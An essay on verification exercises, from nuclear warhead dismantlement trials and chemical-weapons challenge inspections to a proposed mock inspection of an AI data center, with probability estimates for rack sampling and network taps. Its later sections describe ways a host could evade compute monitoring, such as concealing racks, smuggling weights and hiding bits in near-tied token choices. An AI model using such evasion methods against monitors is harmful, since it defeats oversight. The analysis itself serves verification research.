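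A 2015 paper by Norway and the United Kingdom distinguishes between confidence, a judgment based on evidence, and trust, a belief about the other side's intentions. Inspectors can mistake one for the other, so some of the "high confidence" of 2009 may have been trust. By 2015, the two countries and King's College London had run six exercises with students to study how people form such judgments.

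### Trusting a box that the other side could have altered

The 2009 information barrier used a germanium detector to record the energies of the gamma rays coming from the container. A small computer compared them with those of the declared material, lit one of two lights and deleted the data.

A later version measured real plutonium. Weapons-grade plutonium has a high ratio of the isotope plutonium-239 to plutonium-240, and both isotopes emit characteristic gamma rays. A state may consider the exact ratio in its warheads secret, so the box shows only whether the ratio exceeds an agreed threshold. In 2012 the two countries tested the box at Dounreay in Scotland on samples of several hundred grams. They improved the analysis and tested the box again in 2014 on standard samples. It can now confirm weapons-grade plutonium in a laboratory, but its designers still regard it as a research tool.

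Apart from accuracy, each side has to worry that the other has altered the box. The host could make it show green for anything, and the inspectors could make it record secrets. Taking the box apart after use would show the inspectors whether the host had altered it, but by then the processing module has handled secret measurements and the host will not release it, so most of the checking must happen beforehand. Britain and Norway used ordinary commercial parts and a modular design, so that inspectors could ask the host to replace any module and then examine the one they had removed. They also wrote the software twice, once in a language that people can read fairly easily and once in instructions close to what the processor runs, to find out which version was easier to check.

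Random selection also helps. In 2010 Torland offered a batch of seals, and the Norwegians picked one set to use and another to take home and test destructively. Suppose a host supplies ten devices, the inspectors choose one to use and one to take apart, and the test always exposes tampering. The host does best by doctoring five, which gives it about a 28% chance (5/10 × 5/9) of getting a doctored device into use undetected and a 50% chance of being caught. If the inspectors test three devices, the host's best chance falls to about 13%. But random selection works only if nobody can swap the chosen device before it goes into use, and in the 2010 exercise both sides lost sight of the selected seals at some points on the way to the container.

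Cliff and colleagues point out that someone could also copy or alter the data as it passes from the detector to the computer. At that stage the data still contains the full measurement, because the computer has not yet filtered it. In the 2009 exercise the players only pretended to authenticate their equipment, because doing it properly was too difficult.

Even a perfect information barrier would leave what specialists call the initialization problem, which is how to establish at the outset that the declared warhead is a warhead. A green light shows only that a container holds plutonium of a certain grade, so a host could pass the test with a lump of plutonium and keep the warhead, or remove some of the material from a real warhead first. An earlier information barrier, developed by the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency between 1996 and 2002, also checked that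 the mass exceeded a threshold. That makes cheating harder, but it requires the host to declare something about the mass, which the host may also consider secret.

### LETTERPRESS and NuDiVe

Britain and Norway next joined the United States and Sweden in the Quad, a partnership of two nuclear-armed and two non-nuclear states. Its first joint activity was a role-played inspection named LETTERPRESS, which *Highlights of the Quad Multilateral Nuclear Arms Control Research Initiative LETTERPRESS Simulation* (2019) presents as a way for states with and without nuclear weapons to work on verification together. The four countries held it in 2017 at Royal Air Force Honington, a former British weapons base, according to ExchangeMonitor's *NNSA Touts Role in Multilateral Nonproliferation Program* (2017).

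Germany and France opened the work to more countries with the Nuclear Disarmament Verification (NuDiVe) exercises at the Jülich research center in Germany. *Moving From Paper To Practice In Nuclear Disarmament Verification* (Niemeyer, Geisel-Brinck and colleagues, 2020) explains that the first, in September 2019, was part of an international partnership on disarmament verification. The exercise addressed the same question as the British and Norwegian ones, which Forschungszentrum Jülich's *Nuclear Disarmament* (2019) describes as how to be sure that someone has destroyed a warhead when inspectors may not approach it. The organizers concentrated on written procedures and on how the two teams interacted. They also appointed a separate team of evaluators, and the Global Partnership notes that their report covered both strengths and possible improvements.

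A second round in April 2022 involved seven inspectors and seven hosts. The University of Hamburg, which helped to organize it, says that the players used more advanced measuring technology and that the planners drew on the 2019 evaluation. The planners published their procedures and findings as fully as they could so that others could build on them. Five days of play had taken thousands of hours of work, which limits how often anyone can repeat such an exercise. Hebel, Kuhr and colleagues (2022) built a digital version, described in *Disarmament inspections in virtual reality*, that might make the exercise easier to repeat, although it cannot reveal physical problems such as seals peeling off painted walls.

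### What a surrogate leaves out

The choice of surrogate affects what an exercise can test. Cobalt-60 emits gamma rays but no neutrons, so in 2009 the neutron monitors could not have detected the pretend plutonium if someone had carried it out of the building. For NuDiVe 2022 the organizers used barium and californium, according to the University of Hamburg's *International Exercise on Nuclear Disarmament* (2022). This was a closer match because californium, like plutonium, emits neutrons.

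An exercise with a mock-up cannot show how much an inspection would reveal about a real weapon. The Norwegian hosts of 2009 guarded what they had decided to treat as secret, but because they knew no warhead designs, they could not have noticed some of the leaks that Field Test 34 found, such as the antenna on the casing. A mock-up also cannot test whether inspectors would tell a real warhead from a good fake. Field Test 34 could measure both because it used real weapons, but that meant only Americans could take part. None of these dismantlement exercises has combined foreign inspectors with a real weapon. The Black Sea experiment of 1989 did bring foreign scientists to a real warhead, which stayed in its launch tube.

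No nuclear-armed state has yet dismantled warheads under a treaty that uses any of these procedures. The United States and Russia have agreed to limit missiles, bombers and deployed warheads, but each has dismantled its retired warheads without the other's inspectors watching.

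## Practice inspections at chemical plants, military bases and test sites

Two decades before the British-Norwegian exercise with a mock bomb, the British government let practice inspectors into sites that held real bombs. It wanted to know whether a country could prove that a secret site held no chemical weapons without revealing what was kept there.

### Britain's practice challenge inspections

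In the late 1980s, diplomats in Geneva were negotiating the Chemical Weapons Convention. One part of the draft let any member demand a challenge inspection anywhere in another member's territory, and the host could not refuse. In *Inspections on Request*, Cooper (1990), technical adviser to the British delegation, gives a nuclear missile assembly plant and a military command complex as examples of places an accuser might name.

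A defense minister told Parliament in November 1990 that Britain had just completed a two-year series of six practice challenge inspections at government sites. The aim was to see whether Britain could demonstrate compliance while protecting its security, and to draw lessons for the Geneva negotiations (Hansard, 1990). The minister said no other country had done practical work on challenge inspections before.

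The early inspections went badly. Hosts granted access only a little at a time, and inspectors who had argued to get into a building sometimes found it empty. Cooper reports that this made inspectors more suspicious and demanding.

The British then tried a procedure they called random selective access. At a Royal Air Force station that stored nuclear weapons, the hosts told the inspectors they could enter 20% of the bunkers, of their choice. Some of the chosen bunkers contained nuclear weapons. The inspectors waited outside while the hosts covered sensitive features, and checks on the hosts' staff made sure nobody carried anything out. The inspectors had no portable equipment for examining the inside of a weapon, so they could not confirm that its payload wasn't chemical. Cooper thought equipment developed later would have made this simple.

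The hosts used the same method at a site that designed and made parts for nuclear weapons. They divided its most sensitive building into about 40 zones, whose boundaries did not always follow the walls, and offered the inspectors access to up to 20% of them. Some zones were so secret that the hosts divided them again and offered access to only a percentage of the pieces.

Random selection of zones works well against a violation that needs a lot of room, such as a production line, but poorly against a few shells in a cupboard. If inspectors enter eight zones out of 40 and the host has hidden everything in one zone, they have a 20% chance of entering it. Their chance of entering at least one zone with hidden material rises to about 69% if the material fills five zones and 92% if it fills ten. Dividing a zone again makes small items even harder to find. Cooper therefore overstates the case in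 arguing that the inspectors' free choice of zones, which the hosts could not have predicted, practically ruled out chemical weapons in any of them.

Cooper says that the covers and the limit on zones kept the inspectors, one of whom was a nuclear scientist, from working out what the building was for or how much material it handled. Unlike the American organizers of Field Test 34, he gives no count of the classified items that inspectors picked up, and he worked for the government whose procedure he was recommending. These were also national exercises, so the inspectors probably had less reason to pry than a rival country's inspectors would.

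John Walker of the British Foreign Office later summarized the lessons for a workshop whose proceedings were published as *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Tucker 2002). His main conclusion was that a host who prepares carefully can allow some form of access to any building, however sensitive. He advised hosts to find the right answer before replying to a question, and to meet the inspectors twice a day. He also warned them against being too helpful, because inspectors in the trials had begun to feel that they were being led around.

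### From practice to treaty text

Britain submitted its results to the Geneva negotiations in July 1990. *The Protection of Confidential Information Under the Projected Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greco, 1991) notes that by the following year the draft treaty's rules for challenge inspections included managed access. The finished convention lists measures that a host may propose, including removing sensitive papers from offices, shrouding equipment, logging off computers and letting inspectors choose a percentage of the buildings to inspect. Cooper had described all of these in 1990, some in almost the same words. Other countries also ran trials and made proposals, but the British practice inspections clearly influenced the text.

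The practice inspections did less to settle the political argument. Greco reports that support was growing within the US administration in 1991 for a limited right to refuse inspections. Britain's own trials had suggested that a well-prepared host could open almost anything, but Britain still joined Australia, Japan and the United States in proposing that inspectors should need the host's approval to set a site's boundary. China had argued in 1990 that the treaty organization's executive council should decide whether each inspection went ahead.

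Under the final rules, the host cannot refuse an inspection once it has been authorized. Arms Control Law's *Novichok and the Chemical Weapons Convention* explains that the host can use managed access to close parts of a site to inspectors, but not the whole site. The council can stop an inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours.

### Trial inspections in the chemical industry

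Most inspections under the convention would be routine visits to ordinary factories, because many industrial chemicals can also be used to make weapons. Governments tested these visits as well. Conference on Disarmament (1989) reproduces West Germany's report on a trial held on February 9 of that year to test individual provisions of the draft treaty. The plant made several products, including a chemical the treaty would control. Egypt, Switzerland and Spain reported their own trials over the next two years, and Iran held one at a pesticide plant in June 1990.

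According to the chronology printed with Cooper's article, Canada used its second trial, at a pharmaceutical site in Quebec, to examine whether inspectors could follow a controlled chemical through the company's records as the plant used it up, and how this would affect business secrets. The Canadians also tried using the plant's quality-control procedures as a second check. Walker also recommended audit trails, and noted that documents kept for domestic regulators can speed up an inspection. Such records are useful partly because a company keeps them for other reasons and would have to make them all agree in order to cheat.

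According to Greco, several of the national reports found that inspectors and plant staff resolved disputes over confidential information quickly when they cooperated. That is encouraging for routine visits, although these were all cooperative trials.

Time and team size were harder to rehearse. A challenge inspection lasts at most 84 consecutive hours, including nights, unless the host agrees to extend it. Tucker lists eight countries that had held trial challenge inspections by 2002, including Brazil, India, Pakistan and the United States. He notes that all the trials used teams of roughly ten people, though a large military base or chemical complex might need many more. The fictional case at the 2002 workshop called for 30 inspectors at a 700-acre complex, but the airlines could carry only ten of them per flight.

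### The search for a hidden explosion

Inspectors under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which bans all nuclear explosions, may have to search an area of up to 1,000 square kilometers for evidence of an explosion. The treaty is not in force because several of the 44 countries that must ratify it have not done so. Until it enters into force, nobody can request an inspection, so the CTBTO, the organization that would carry one out, can only practice.

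The CTBTO held its first full exercise in September 2008 at Semipalatinsk, where the Soviet half of the Joint Verification Experiment had taken place 20 years earlier. In the scenario, a state called Fiducia accused its neighbor Arcania of a nuclear test on August 22. The Arms Control Association reports that about 40 inspectors from 22 countries received part of this scenario as background before they started. According to the Acronym Institute, a disarmament group, 185 people took part, including about 50 from Kazakhstan who helped with transport and other support. Johnson's *Despatch 2 from the CTBT Integrated Field Exercise in Arcania* (2008) describes terrible weather that held up helicopter flights and some of the fieldwork. The exercise ended after more than three weeks "without evidence of nuclear explosion", according to the CTBTO's *Integrated Field Exercise 2008 concludes successfully*.

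The second exercise took place beside the Dead Sea in Jordan in November and December 2014. *Did Maridia Conduct a Nuclear Test Explosion?* (Mackby, 2015) describes it in detail. About 200 experts from 44 countries took part, with 150 tonnes of equipment. Forty of them played the inspectors and about 25 played officials of Maridia, the accused state. A control team kept the exercise within a scenario that Peter Sankey of Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment had helped to write and that the inspectors had not seen in full. A separate evaluation team observed everyone. One member of the Maridian team was a physicist from the American laboratory that had developed the inspectors' system for sampling gas from soil, so the hosts understood at least one of the instruments very well.

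The inspectors knew that monitoring stations had recorded a small seismic event on October 28 and then detected xenon-133, a radioactive gas that nuclear explosions produce. They began with satellite images, helicopter flights and seismic sensors, and marked 29 areas of interest. After ten days, two areas stood out. At one, a short dirt road ended at a locked door in a hillside, and someone had recently laid stones there to form a staging area. The other was an old quarry with cracked buildings and a pipe with wires coming out of it. Maridia declared the quarry a restricted site, which the treaty allows for areas of up to four square kilometers, and said that permission to bring in drilling machines usually took three weeks. It also threatened to bar the inspectors from the hillside after the cap of a pipe came off in an inspector's hand.

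Delay helps a guilty host because the evidence decays. Xenon-133 loses half its radioactivity every 5.24 days, so only about 1% remains five weeks after an explosion. Argon-37, another gas that inspectors look for, has a half-life of 35 days, so half would remain. The drills reached the two sites on November 26, and gas from beneath the quarry contained argon-37 and two forms of xenon. An expert told Mackby that the levels could be considered strong evidence of a nuclear explosion. Maridia continued to blame an earthquake and a factory making medical isotopes. The treaty leaves the verdict to its member states, so the inspectors finished by reporting their findings.

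CTBTO's *Largest-ever CTBT on-site inspection exercise concludes successfully* quotes the preliminary verdict of John Walker, who led the evaluation team. He called the exercise successful "on its own terms" and a clear improvement on both the 2008 exercise and three smaller rehearsals. Sankey wanted the teams to upload and process information faster. A CTBTO (2015) paper on the sensors that detect aftershocks says that the mountainous terrain limited them considerably, in ways that the rehearsals in Austria and Hungary had given no reason to expect. Rodents chewed through cables almost every day, and some data were lost.

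The exercise was also shorter than a real inspection, which can last up to 130 days. The organizers allowed 30 days and cut the first phase from 25 days to ten. The shorter time made the search harder, but other conditions were easier than in a real inspection. As *the gap between On-Site Inspection and Integrated Field Exercise* (2025) points out, the organizers of an exercise can choose where to hold it. In a real case, a country that had secretly tested a weapon would have chosen the place to suit its own purposes.

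### Real secrets or a hidden answer

The British trials and the test-ban exercises have opposite strengths. The British sites held real secrets, so the hosts had good reason to restrict access and could learn what burden this placed on them. But the sites held no chemical weapons, so the trials could not show how often inspectors would miss a violation. In Jordan, the inspectors could have reached the wrong conclusion, because other people had decided in advance what there was to find. However, Maridia's secrets were invented, so nobody's real security depended on how well its officials guarded them.

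A hidden scenario does not by itself give a detection probability either. The CTBTO has run one scenario per exercise, and two results six years apart are too few to calculate a rate. It scheduled a third exercise in Namibia for October and November 2026 (CTBTO, 2025). Field Test 34 came closer to combining the two designs, with dozens of real and fake weapons in plants that held real secrets.

An AI trial could combine them more easily, because a separate team could start a forbidden training run on some days and not on others. In *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*, the head of Amodo cites the British practice inspections as a precedent and proposes similar experiments in British data centers. Random selective access would need some changes in a data center. A large training run occupies many machines, so a random sample would probably include some of them, but the operator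 could stop the run or move it over the network while the inspectors walked to the rack. The hosts at the air force station could hardly have emptied a bunker that quickly without anyone noticing.

### Rehearsed but never requested

As of July 2025, no country had requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1997, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). Members have asked the OPCW, which carries out the convention's inspections, to investigate suspected chemical attacks in Syria and elsewhere, but under other arrangements. Tucker suggests that countries hold back partly because an accuser may have to reveal how it obtained its intelligence, and the accused may demand an inspection in return. By 2002 the United States had repeatedly accused Iran of violations without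 requesting a challenge inspection.

The OPCW still runs practice inspections, and in May 2025, 13 of its inspectors worked through challenge-inspection scenarios in Slovakia using live chemical agents. But inspectors normally serve for no more than seven years, so those who learn from one exercise may leave before the next. In 2024, members agreed to let the organization rehire some former inspectors.

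The OPCW's report also lists obstacles that a trial with a willing host would not reveal. Of the convention's 193 members, 51 had not told the organization where inspectors should enter the country. Its list of radio frequencies that inspectors may use had no entry for 107 members.

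## How a mock inspection of an AI data center would work

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have run a mock inspection of an AI data center with one team playing a rival state's inspectors. The closest events have been meetings. In April 2026, about 60 arms control professionals, researchers and students spent two days with Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre studying data on past treaties. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) used the data to propose an inspectorate for a future AI treaty. In May, more than 100 researchers and engineers discussed how outsiders could obtain trustworthy evidence about AI systems without unrestricted access, according to the organizers' summary, *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026).

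Nobody seems to have published a full procedure, but papers on AI verification and arms control exercises cover most of what one would need. A mock inspection could use a data center covered by the simple agreement between two rival states, in which the host promises to run existing models and train no new ones. Suppose the site holds 1,000 racks, which are tall cabinets of servers, with 72 AI chips in each. The site's own staff would play the hosts, and outsiders would play the inspectors. A control team would plant some violations beforehand and tell only the few hosts who had to hide them.

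The type of agreement affects who inspects and what they may see. A dataset by Andersson Sundén and colleagues covers 99 verification mechanisms in 33 treaties.

In treaties between two states, the parties inspect each other in 95% of cases, while treaties with more members use an institution's inspectors in 47% of cases. According to Uppsala University's *Who Watches?*, institutional inspectors tend to get access to wider areas, while states inspecting each other tend to examine particular items in more depth. A rehearsal for a two-state agreement would therefore give a few foreign specialists a close look at selected racks. Pay could make these specialists hard to find. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that an international inspector earns $80,000 to $130,000 a year, compared with $500,000 to $3 million for a senior engineer at a leading AI developer.

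### The steps and the secrets they expose

The protective measures in this table mostly adapt managed access from chemical and nuclear inspections.

| Step | Secret at risk | Managed-access measure |
|---|---|---|
| Site declaration | Cluster design | The host gives cryptographic commitments to the details and reveals only those the inspectors select |
| Notice | Customer data on screens and papers | The host gets a few hours to clear them away but may not move hardware |
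| Perimeter control | Security layout | The host's guards search outgoing equipment while inspectors watch from agreed posts |
| Floor-plan and power checks | Security layout, how busy the site is | The plan omits cameras and alarms, and the host gives hourly power totals for each hall |
| Chip counts by serial number | Cluster design, who owns which chips | A computer on site compares the numbers with the declaration and shows only mismatches |
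| Random selection of racks | Weights and customer data in memory | The host clears the memory under observation and covers neighboring racks |
| Cabling checks | Cluster design | The host covers everything except cables that leave the group of chips under inspection |
| Log review | Customer data, training methods | The logs show times, chips and traffic totals, but no content |
| Interviews | Training methods, security layout | Inspectors keep to agreed topics |
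| Exit report | Any of these | The host checks the draft for secrets but cannot delete a finding |

The host first makes a declaration, so that inspectors have something to check. Scher and Thiergart propose that countries report their AI data centers and keep a registry of the chips inside, updated whenever chips change hands. The host should commit to its records before it learns the date of a visit, so that it cannot rewrite them to fit. A host with a few hours' notice has little time to remove dozens of racks, but it can stop a training run with a single command. Inspectors therefore have to look for past training in the records.

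*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) lists several ways to hide chips inside a declared data center. The host could leave them in plain sight among the declared ones, put them in an area that supposedly has none, build a secret room, or move them during the visit to places the inspectors have already checked. Inspectors can detect extra chips among the declared ones by counting, and can make it harder to move chips during the visit by watching the exits and corridors. The host could also claim that the chips the inspectors ask for have just been shipped elsewhere, so the paper suggests requiring sites to keep chips for a minimum period.

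Hidden rooms are easiest to find while a building is under construction. Baker and colleagues point out that the International Atomic Energy Agency checks the designs of nuclear facilities and visits during construction to look for hidden rooms and pipes. At an existing data center, inspectors would have to compare the building plans with their own measurements.

Inspectors could use electricity bills as a rough check on the number of racks in the whole building. If each rack draws 100 kilowatts, 1,000 declared racks draw 100 megawatts, and 20 hidden racks add only 2 megawatts. Ordinary changes in workload and cooling could hide a difference of that size, but not the power drawn by an extra hall of racks.

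Reading serial numbers gives a more exact count but takes time. At 30 seconds a chip, ten inspectors would need 60 hours to read all 72,000 numbers. A challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention lasts 84 hours. If the inspectors opened only 100 racks, they would need six hours.

### Choosing the racks

Suppose 20 of the 1,000 racks are undeclared or altered, and inspectors open 100 at random. The probability that they miss all 20 is

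(900/1000) × (899/999) × … × (881/981) ≈ 12%,

so they find at least one with a probability of about 88%. They would need to open 138 racks to reach 95%. Larger violations are much easier to find. A holding of 5,000 chips would fill 70 racks, and a random sample of 100 would include at least one of those more than 99.9% of the time.

The result depends heavily on whether the host can influence the choice:

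| How inspectors choose and open 100 racks | Chance of finding at least one altered rack |
|---|---|
| At random, with no interference | 88% |
| The host may refuse one selected rack | 61% |
| The host may refuse two | 32% |
| The host may refuse five | 1% |
| Each altered rack in the sample has a 50% chance of being restored before inspectors reach it | 64% |
| Inspectors open ten whole rows of ten, and the host has put all the altered racks in two rows | 19% |
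| The host may put 20 racks off limits before the draw | 0% |

If the host can refuse access to even five of 100 selected racks, it can keep inspectors from seeing almost every altered rack in the sample. Inspectors should insist on seeing every selected rack, with sensitive parts covered if necessary, as in the British practice inspections.

The two sides can also choose the racks at random together. Each commits to a secret number, both reveal their numbers, and an agreed formula turns the sum into a list of racks. Neither side can control which racks are chosen unless it knows the other's number in advance. If the program names only ten racks at a time, the host has less opportunity to repair the others.

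These figures assume that inspectors recognize every altered rack they open. If they overlook half of the altered racks they open, the 88% chance falls to 64%. At the lowest level of access in Field Test 34, inspectors identified only 3% of the fake weapons, and at that rate the chance here would be about 6%. The inspectors' actual success rate can't be calculated in advance, but a mock inspection can measure it if the control team plants enough altered racks.

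### Cables, logs and interviews

An inspector can learn a good deal from the cables without reading any data, because training sends far more traffic between machines than inference does. Scher and Thiergart propose dividing the chips into groups of, for example, 128. Fast cables would join the chips within a group, while the group's link to everything else would be fast enough to carry text but too slow for training. Inspectors would check where the outgoing cables lead and how much they can carry, then seal the cables and leave cameras behind.

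A single group of 128 chips would need about 19 years to do the training that 10,000 chips could do in 90 days. The limit would be weaker against training methods that need separate groups to exchange updates only rarely. Inspectors would also have to be sure there was no hidden second cable.

Logs cover the time between visits. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes randomly sampling records that the host has already committed to. In a mock inspection, the inspectors could pick several hours from the past month and ask which chips were running, what they were working on, and how much power they drew. They could also check whether the answers are plausible. As an example of an implausible answer, Baker and colleagues describe a major AI company claiming to have spent $1 billion of computing on weather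 simulations. But the host's own software writes the logs, so checking them requires independent evidence, such as from network taps and recomputation.

Inspectors could interview the people who would have to keep a violation secret. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification, three of which rely on people: interviews, whistleblower programs and national intelligence. They consider these three unusually practical at short notice. They suggest letting staff see some of their employer's declarations in confidence and meet inspectors regularly in person. This would make it harder for the employer to isolate someone who wanted to report a false declaration.

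The more people take part in a violation, the more likely one of them is to give it away. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 names 85 core contributors. If each of 85 people independently had a 2% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one would is 82%. With ten people it is 18%, and a careful state would choose the ten most loyal. Baker and colleagues also warn that AI systems could take over more of the engineering, leaving fewer people to interview, although technicians would probably still build and maintain the machines.

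The exit report should separate what inspectors saw from what they suspect and list every place they could not check. For an unexplained mismatch, Baker and colleagues suggest first asking for clarification, with a focused investigation or a temporary shutdown of the chips concerned as possible later steps.

### Can physical access replace missing technology?

Scher and Thiergart's clearest example of inspections replacing immature technology is checking where chips are. Inspectors can already count chips and install cameras. A chip could also prove roughly where it is by answering timed signals from servers around the world, but anyone who extracted its secret key could make another machine answer in its place. Scher and Thiergart expected secure versions of this technology to take at least two years.

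The argument works well for location and wiring, which people can see, but less well for the contents of a computation, which they can't. David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, concludes in the summary *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* that a treaty to pause training today would probably require shutting data centers down and relying on inspectors and satellites, and that better technical tools would let operators turn the data centers back on. Inspectors can check fairly easily that a building is idle, so a mock inspection would be most informative at a working site, where it could show how much activity a treaty could permit while relying on human access.

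Baker and colleagues put less weight on inspections. They class cameras, checks of building designs and searches for undeclared clusters as supplements to their six layers, because a host could get around them or they cover too little. An inspector searching for a hidden data center has to know where to look, and the host might have built it underground or underwater. Scher and Thiergart partly agree, since they also prefer tracking chips to searching for secret buildings. Baker and colleagues' plan would still need inspectors to check random samples of chips from the factory to their destruction.

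Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, places trial data center audits and inspections last in a five-phase plan for an international AI agency. Government institutes would first test new models, then develop shared methods while countries agreed on safety rules at summits. The agency would next check whether companies followed the rules, mainly from documents and remote monitoring. In the fifth phase, inspectors would visit only the largest clusters and open randomly chosen racks to see whether anyone had tampered with the monitoring features on the chips.

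This order makes sense if those features work by then. If they don't, inspections will have to verify more, and the first rehearsal should come early, as Britain's did. Belfield also expects the agency to consist of American allies, without China, partly because of fears of espionage. Allies could practice the procedure together, but a host would have less reason to guard secrets from them than from a rival.

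### Trade secrets and security

Operators have good reasons to keep inspectors out. Belfield recalls that the American pharmaceutical industry lobbied in the 1990s against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because it feared losing trade secrets. The security risks at a data center may be greater. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, explains that attackers can work out encryption keys by measuring hardware's power use or electromagnetic emissions, and that today's AI chips are probably poorly defended against this. Attackers can also steal model weights, or tamper with cables and cooling systems before they are installed. An inspector's power meter could therefore be used for spying, and a replacement cable could contain a spying device.

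The size of a model's weights offers little protection against copying. DeepSeek-R1's weights take up 1.3 trillion bytes, which would fit on a pocket-sized drive and take 22 minutes to copy at a billion bytes a second.

Most of these risks can be managed. Inspectors can leave their electronics outside, as they did in the British-Norwegian exercises, and use instruments that both sides have examined. The host's staff can handle all the hardware, so inspectors never plug anything in. Clearing a rack's memory before opening it protects the weights but also destroys evidence of what the rack was doing. The host would first have to save a sealed copy of the memory for later checks on a computer that both sides trust.

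*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, suggests less physical access for foreign inspectors and more automated monitoring at the most sensitive sites. This would reassure armed forces and leading developers, but it would also make verification depend most on untested technology at the sites where a state has the strongest reasons to cheat.

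Supporters can point out that businesses already accept intrusive inspection. The draft treaty notes that American slaughterhouses may not operate without government inspectors present. A closer precedent is a US program that approves foreign data centers to receive advanced chips. *Export License Exception Expanded*, a summary by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, says that approval may involve agreeing to on-site compliance reviews and new reporting requirements. But the operators get scarce chips in return, and the reviewers come from the country that supplies the chips. The program shows that operators will admit foreign officials for a sufficient reward, but not that they would admit officials from a rival country.

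Panda draws a wider lesson from nuclear history.

*Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda and McKeon, 2026) argues that the main obstacles to strong verification have been political, both at home and abroad. A procedure that protected every secret could still fail if a government did not want inspectors on its territory.

Current security standards give a host little help in deciding what to cover. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* finds that the most widely used standards were not designed for AI training. For example, they do not define weights, training runs and checkpoints (saved copies of a partly trained model) as critical data. The players in a mock inspection would need to write their own list of what to cover.

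A mock inspection would also need permission from several parties. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology has drafted guidance on AI data center security. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* explains that the draft divides responsibility among the data center's operator, its tenants and the model owners, with more emphasis on the operator. An operator could probably show inspectors the floor plan and power meters on its own authority, but opening a rack might require consent from the tenant using it and the company whose model it runs.

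## Hardware pilots and red-team tests on working AI servers

Two companies are building verification equipment on real AI servers. Amodo, an engineering firm in Sheffield, wants to show that a rack of Nvidia H200 chips is running only the inference its operator declares. Lucid Computing, a startup, is fitting several kinds of monitor to two servers at a European research institute. The institute's red team will then try to defeat the monitors. Both firms develop this technology as a business, and Tom Milton, who runs Amodo, says he is "talking our own book" when he urges the British government to invest in it.

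So far the firms have published detailed plans but few measurements. Milton described Amodo's inference pilot as still being built in August 2026, and Lucid's account of its testbed contains no results. The main findings are Amodo's timings for erasing a server's memory.

### How recomputation exposes undeclared work

Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes the pilot as a combination of network taps and DiFR, a way of checking a model's output by running the model again. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has published a fuller account of how such a system could work, in a draft by the researcher Naci Cankaya. In his scheme, a customer's question to a monitored server would leave the following trail:

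1. A tap copies the question as it enters and the answer as it leaves, together with everything else on the cable. It does not sort one kind of traffic from another.
2. The tap turns each group of network packets into a hash, a short fingerprint that reveals nothing about the contents. Only the hashes go to the verifier.
3. The operator keeps the traffic and writes a manifest, a list of what each run of hashes contains, such as one customer's question and the answer from a particular model.
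4. At any later time, the verifier picks some hashes at random. The operator has to feed the traffic behind them into a sealed computer on the site, which confirms that it produces the same hashes.
5. The computer runs the declared model on the declared question and compares the result with the recorded answer.
6. If they match and the model is a permitted one, the verifier learns only that those hashes passed.

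An operator might secretly train a model and send the weights out disguised as answers to customers. The tap would hash them like any other traffic. If the verifier picks one of those hashes and the operator cannot supply matching data, the operator fails the check outright. If the operator does supply the data, the permitted model won't reproduce it. Cankaya would treat this second failure as a reason to investigate, not as proof of cheating.

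The tap captures only the traffic that crosses its cable. Cankaya suggests drawing the boundary around groups of a few hundred chips, so a training run inside one group would go unnoticed until its results left the group. Taps on the faster cables inside a group could capture the gradients themselves, but they are harder to build. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya estimates that taps between a data center and the outside world would add less than 0.01% to the site's upfront cost. He expects that taps on the internal cables will need to be phased in.

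Recomputing everything would take about as much computing as the original work, so the verifier relies on samples. If a share p of the records is false and the verifier checks n of them, the chance of finding at least one false record is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If 1% of the records are false, a verifier that checks 300 of them has a 95% chance of finding at least one false record. It needs 3,000 checks for the same chance if only 0.1% are false. These numbers are the same for small and huge sites, so sampling seems to take very little work.

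However, the amount of data a cheat needs to send usually doesn't depend on the site's total traffic. A site with 200,000 chips that each produce 2,000 tokens a second would send about 35 trillion packets a day if every token went out in its own packet of about 200 bytes. A stolen or secretly trained model of one trillion bytes would fit into 5 billion of those packets, or 0.014%. If each check covers one packet, 3,000 checks that day would catch the transfer about 35% of the time, and the verifier would need some 21,000 to reach 95%. A larger site would need more checks. This is still a tiny fraction of the site's work, but the verifier has to decide how much smuggled data would matter before it can choose a sample size.

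### When the same calculation gives two answers

Recomputation is harder because AI chips often give different outputs for the same input. They round after each addition, so the result depends on the order of the additions, which can vary. Suppose a computer keeps three digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101.

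An AI chip splits long sums among thousands of small processors. The order in which it combines the pieces depends on the type of chip, the software and the batch size, which is the number of requests it handles together. A different order can change the result slightly, and when two next words are almost equally likely, that can change which one the model picks. The rest of the answer may then differ too.

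A verifier that insisted on exact matches would therefore accuse honest operators, but tolerating small differences lets a dishonest operator hide a message in its choices between near-tied words. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* draws on earlier research to estimate that this leaves about 0.1 bits of hidden capacity per token, at least 200 times less than without any checking. The site with 200,000 chips could still leak 40 million bits a second, enough to send out a model of one trillion bytes in under three days.

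On a single server with eight chips, the same leak would take about 160 years to transmit the model. A pilot of that size could measure the leak per token quite well, but the people running it might easily dismiss the result as harmless.

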